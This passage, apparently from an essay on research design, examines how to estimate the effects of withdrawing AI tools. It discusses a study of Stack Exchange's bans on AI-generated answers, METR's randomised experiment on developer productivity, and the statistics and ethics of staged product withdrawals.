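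Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. After ChatGPT's release, 18 of its communities banned AI-generated answers on different dates up to April 2023. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) matched 15 of them to 85 communities without a ban. It measured how many questions people asked each week and what share of questions had an answer within eight hours that the asker accepted.

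| Effect of the ban (standard error) | Ordinary regression | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, all communities | +13.0 log points (4.7) | +7.0 (6.9) |
| Accepted answers, all communities | −3.3 percentage points (1.5) | −2.3 (3.2) |
| Questions, non-technical communities | +22.4 log points (4.6) | +16.8 (8.1) |
| Accepted answers, non-technical communities | −6.7 percentage points (2.5) | −11.4 (5.0) |

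In the ordinary regression across all communities, bans led to more questions and slower answers, but neither effect is significant with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. That method gives smaller estimates but also larger standard errors, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the bans had no effect. Still, the headline figures of +13 per cent and −3.3 points need more caution than Ma and colleagues give them.

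They conclude that the effects occur only in communities outside science and technology. The evidence for this is weak for questions and better for accepted answers. For questions, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gives an estimate of −0.1 log points for technical communities, with a standard error of 9.9, so the difference between the two kinds of community is about 17 points, with a standard error of about 13.

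The size of that effect is hard to explain, however. In non-technical communities, about one question in five normally had an accepted answer within eight hours, so a fall of 11.4 percentage points would cut that share by more than half. Yet a detector flagged only 3.6 per cent of all answers as AI-generated. The detector may have missed many, or AI answers may have been accepted unusually quickly. Ma and colleagues also found that questions in these communities became longer and more subjective after the bans, which would make them slower to answer.

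The communities chose their own dates, and some banned ChatGPT answers within days of its release, which left almost no baseline. More importantly, the bans only changed what members could post in those communities. Members could still ask ChatGPT questions, and could use it to write answers if they were willing to risk suspension. The study is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if ChatGPT itself were withdrawn. People who had been asking it questions might then return to Stack Exchange in much larger numbers.

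### People who refuse to work without AI

Experiments that ask volunteers to give up AI can miss the people who would lose most. From August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on more than 800 tasks they chose themselves (METR, 2026). The developers described each task in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it.

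Among 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Among ten developers who had taken part in METR's early-2025 study, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). That study had found that AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer.

METR regards the new estimates as unreliable and probably too small. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers also said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

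An experiment will underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on 60 tasks and 50 per cent on another 40 of the same length. The average saving is 26 per cent, but if developers submit only the first 60, the experiment will measure 10 per cent.

A staged withdrawal avoids much of the selection bias in experiments that rely on volunteers. If a company retires a coding assistant team by team, its records cover every team and task, including the tasks that developers would have kept out of an experiment. Some developers will respond by using a personal account, putting off work or resigning. The analyst should keep all of them in their randomly assigned groups so that the estimate includes these reactions.

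METR is considering a similar change, in which each developer would use AI for all tasks or none. It expects this to reduce the selection of tasks, but also to discourage more developers from taking part and give less precise results. A company's staff can't decline in the same way, which improves the estimate but can be hard on them. That hardship is a reason to run such studies only when the company would withdraw the tool anyway.

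### Notice and sudden loss

People can anticipate their withdrawal date even when the order is randomised. Once Early loses the tool, users in Late know they will lose it too, and some will leave or rush to make images. The comparison then measures the effect of losing the tool now rather than later, which may be smaller than the effect of losing it rather than keeping it. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* notes that researchers with several treatment dates often assume limited anticipation, meaning that people react no earlier than a known time before their own date.

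The regulator can make that assumption more believable by announcing the withdrawal to everyone at once but telling each district its exact date only two weeks ahead. Analysts would then use the weeks before that notice as the district's baseline. The regulator could also give some randomly chosen districts two days' notice and others four weeks, so that analysts could compare the two groups to measure anticipation directly.

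Short notice is reasonable for an image editor, but not for a companion app or a tool a hospital relies on. The studies of companion users give good reason to expect distress after a sudden loss, so researchers should not withdraw a companion app abruptly to get a cleaner estimate. All users should get adequate notice, a way to export their conversations and information about where to find help. Researchers can still compare two forms of support that seem equally good, such as four weeks of notice and four weeks of gradually shorter sessions.

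Staging can also make a distressing withdrawal safer than closing the app for everyone on the same day. If the first group is small and staff check on its members every week, the company can improve its support before the next group loses the app, or cancel the remaining withdrawals.

### Leaving a known harm in place

The most serious objection to a staged withdrawal is that the late group stays exposed to a product the regulator already thinks is harmful. In South, each group has about 667,000 residents. If removing the tool eventually prevents 16 reports of abusive images a week per million people, an eight-week delay for Late leads to about 85 additional reports, and a four-week delay for Middle leads to about 43. To get a better estimate, the regulator would be accepting roughly 128 more reports in total.

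This drawback disappears if the company can't remove the tool everywhere at once, for instance because a small support team must move business customers to another product. Some users then have to wait, and choosing the order by lottery is at least as fair as letting the company decide. The staging should last no longer than the practical limits require.

Uncertainty about the effect can also justify a delay. If many users might switch to a rival with weaker safeguards, the withdrawal could increase abuse, and nobody knows whether the Early or Late group will be better off. This argument weakens as results come in. The regulator should therefore appoint someone independent to review the data after each block, and should publish in advance how large a fall in reports would end the study and trigger withdrawal everywhere.

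The company can protect users in the late group with stricter filters or an age check until they lose access. This reduces the harm, but the study then estimates the effect of removing a safer version of the tool. The regulator should accept this limitation if the filters work.

A staged withdrawal is not justified when strong evidence already shows that a product is causing severe or irreversible harm and that removing it would help. A regulator should not leave a nudification app running in a third of its districts to measure how many people it hurts there, particularly since the victims never agreed to this. Staging is also unjustified when criminals are exploiting a security flaw, when the law requires immediate removal, or when the results could not change later decisions.

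In those cases, the company should withdraw the product from everyone immediately and preserve the data. Researchers can still use records from before the announcement to identify places that used the product heavily and places that hardly used it, then compare the two groups. Their estimate will require stronger assumptions than one from a staged withdrawal, but that doesn't justify leaving people exposed.
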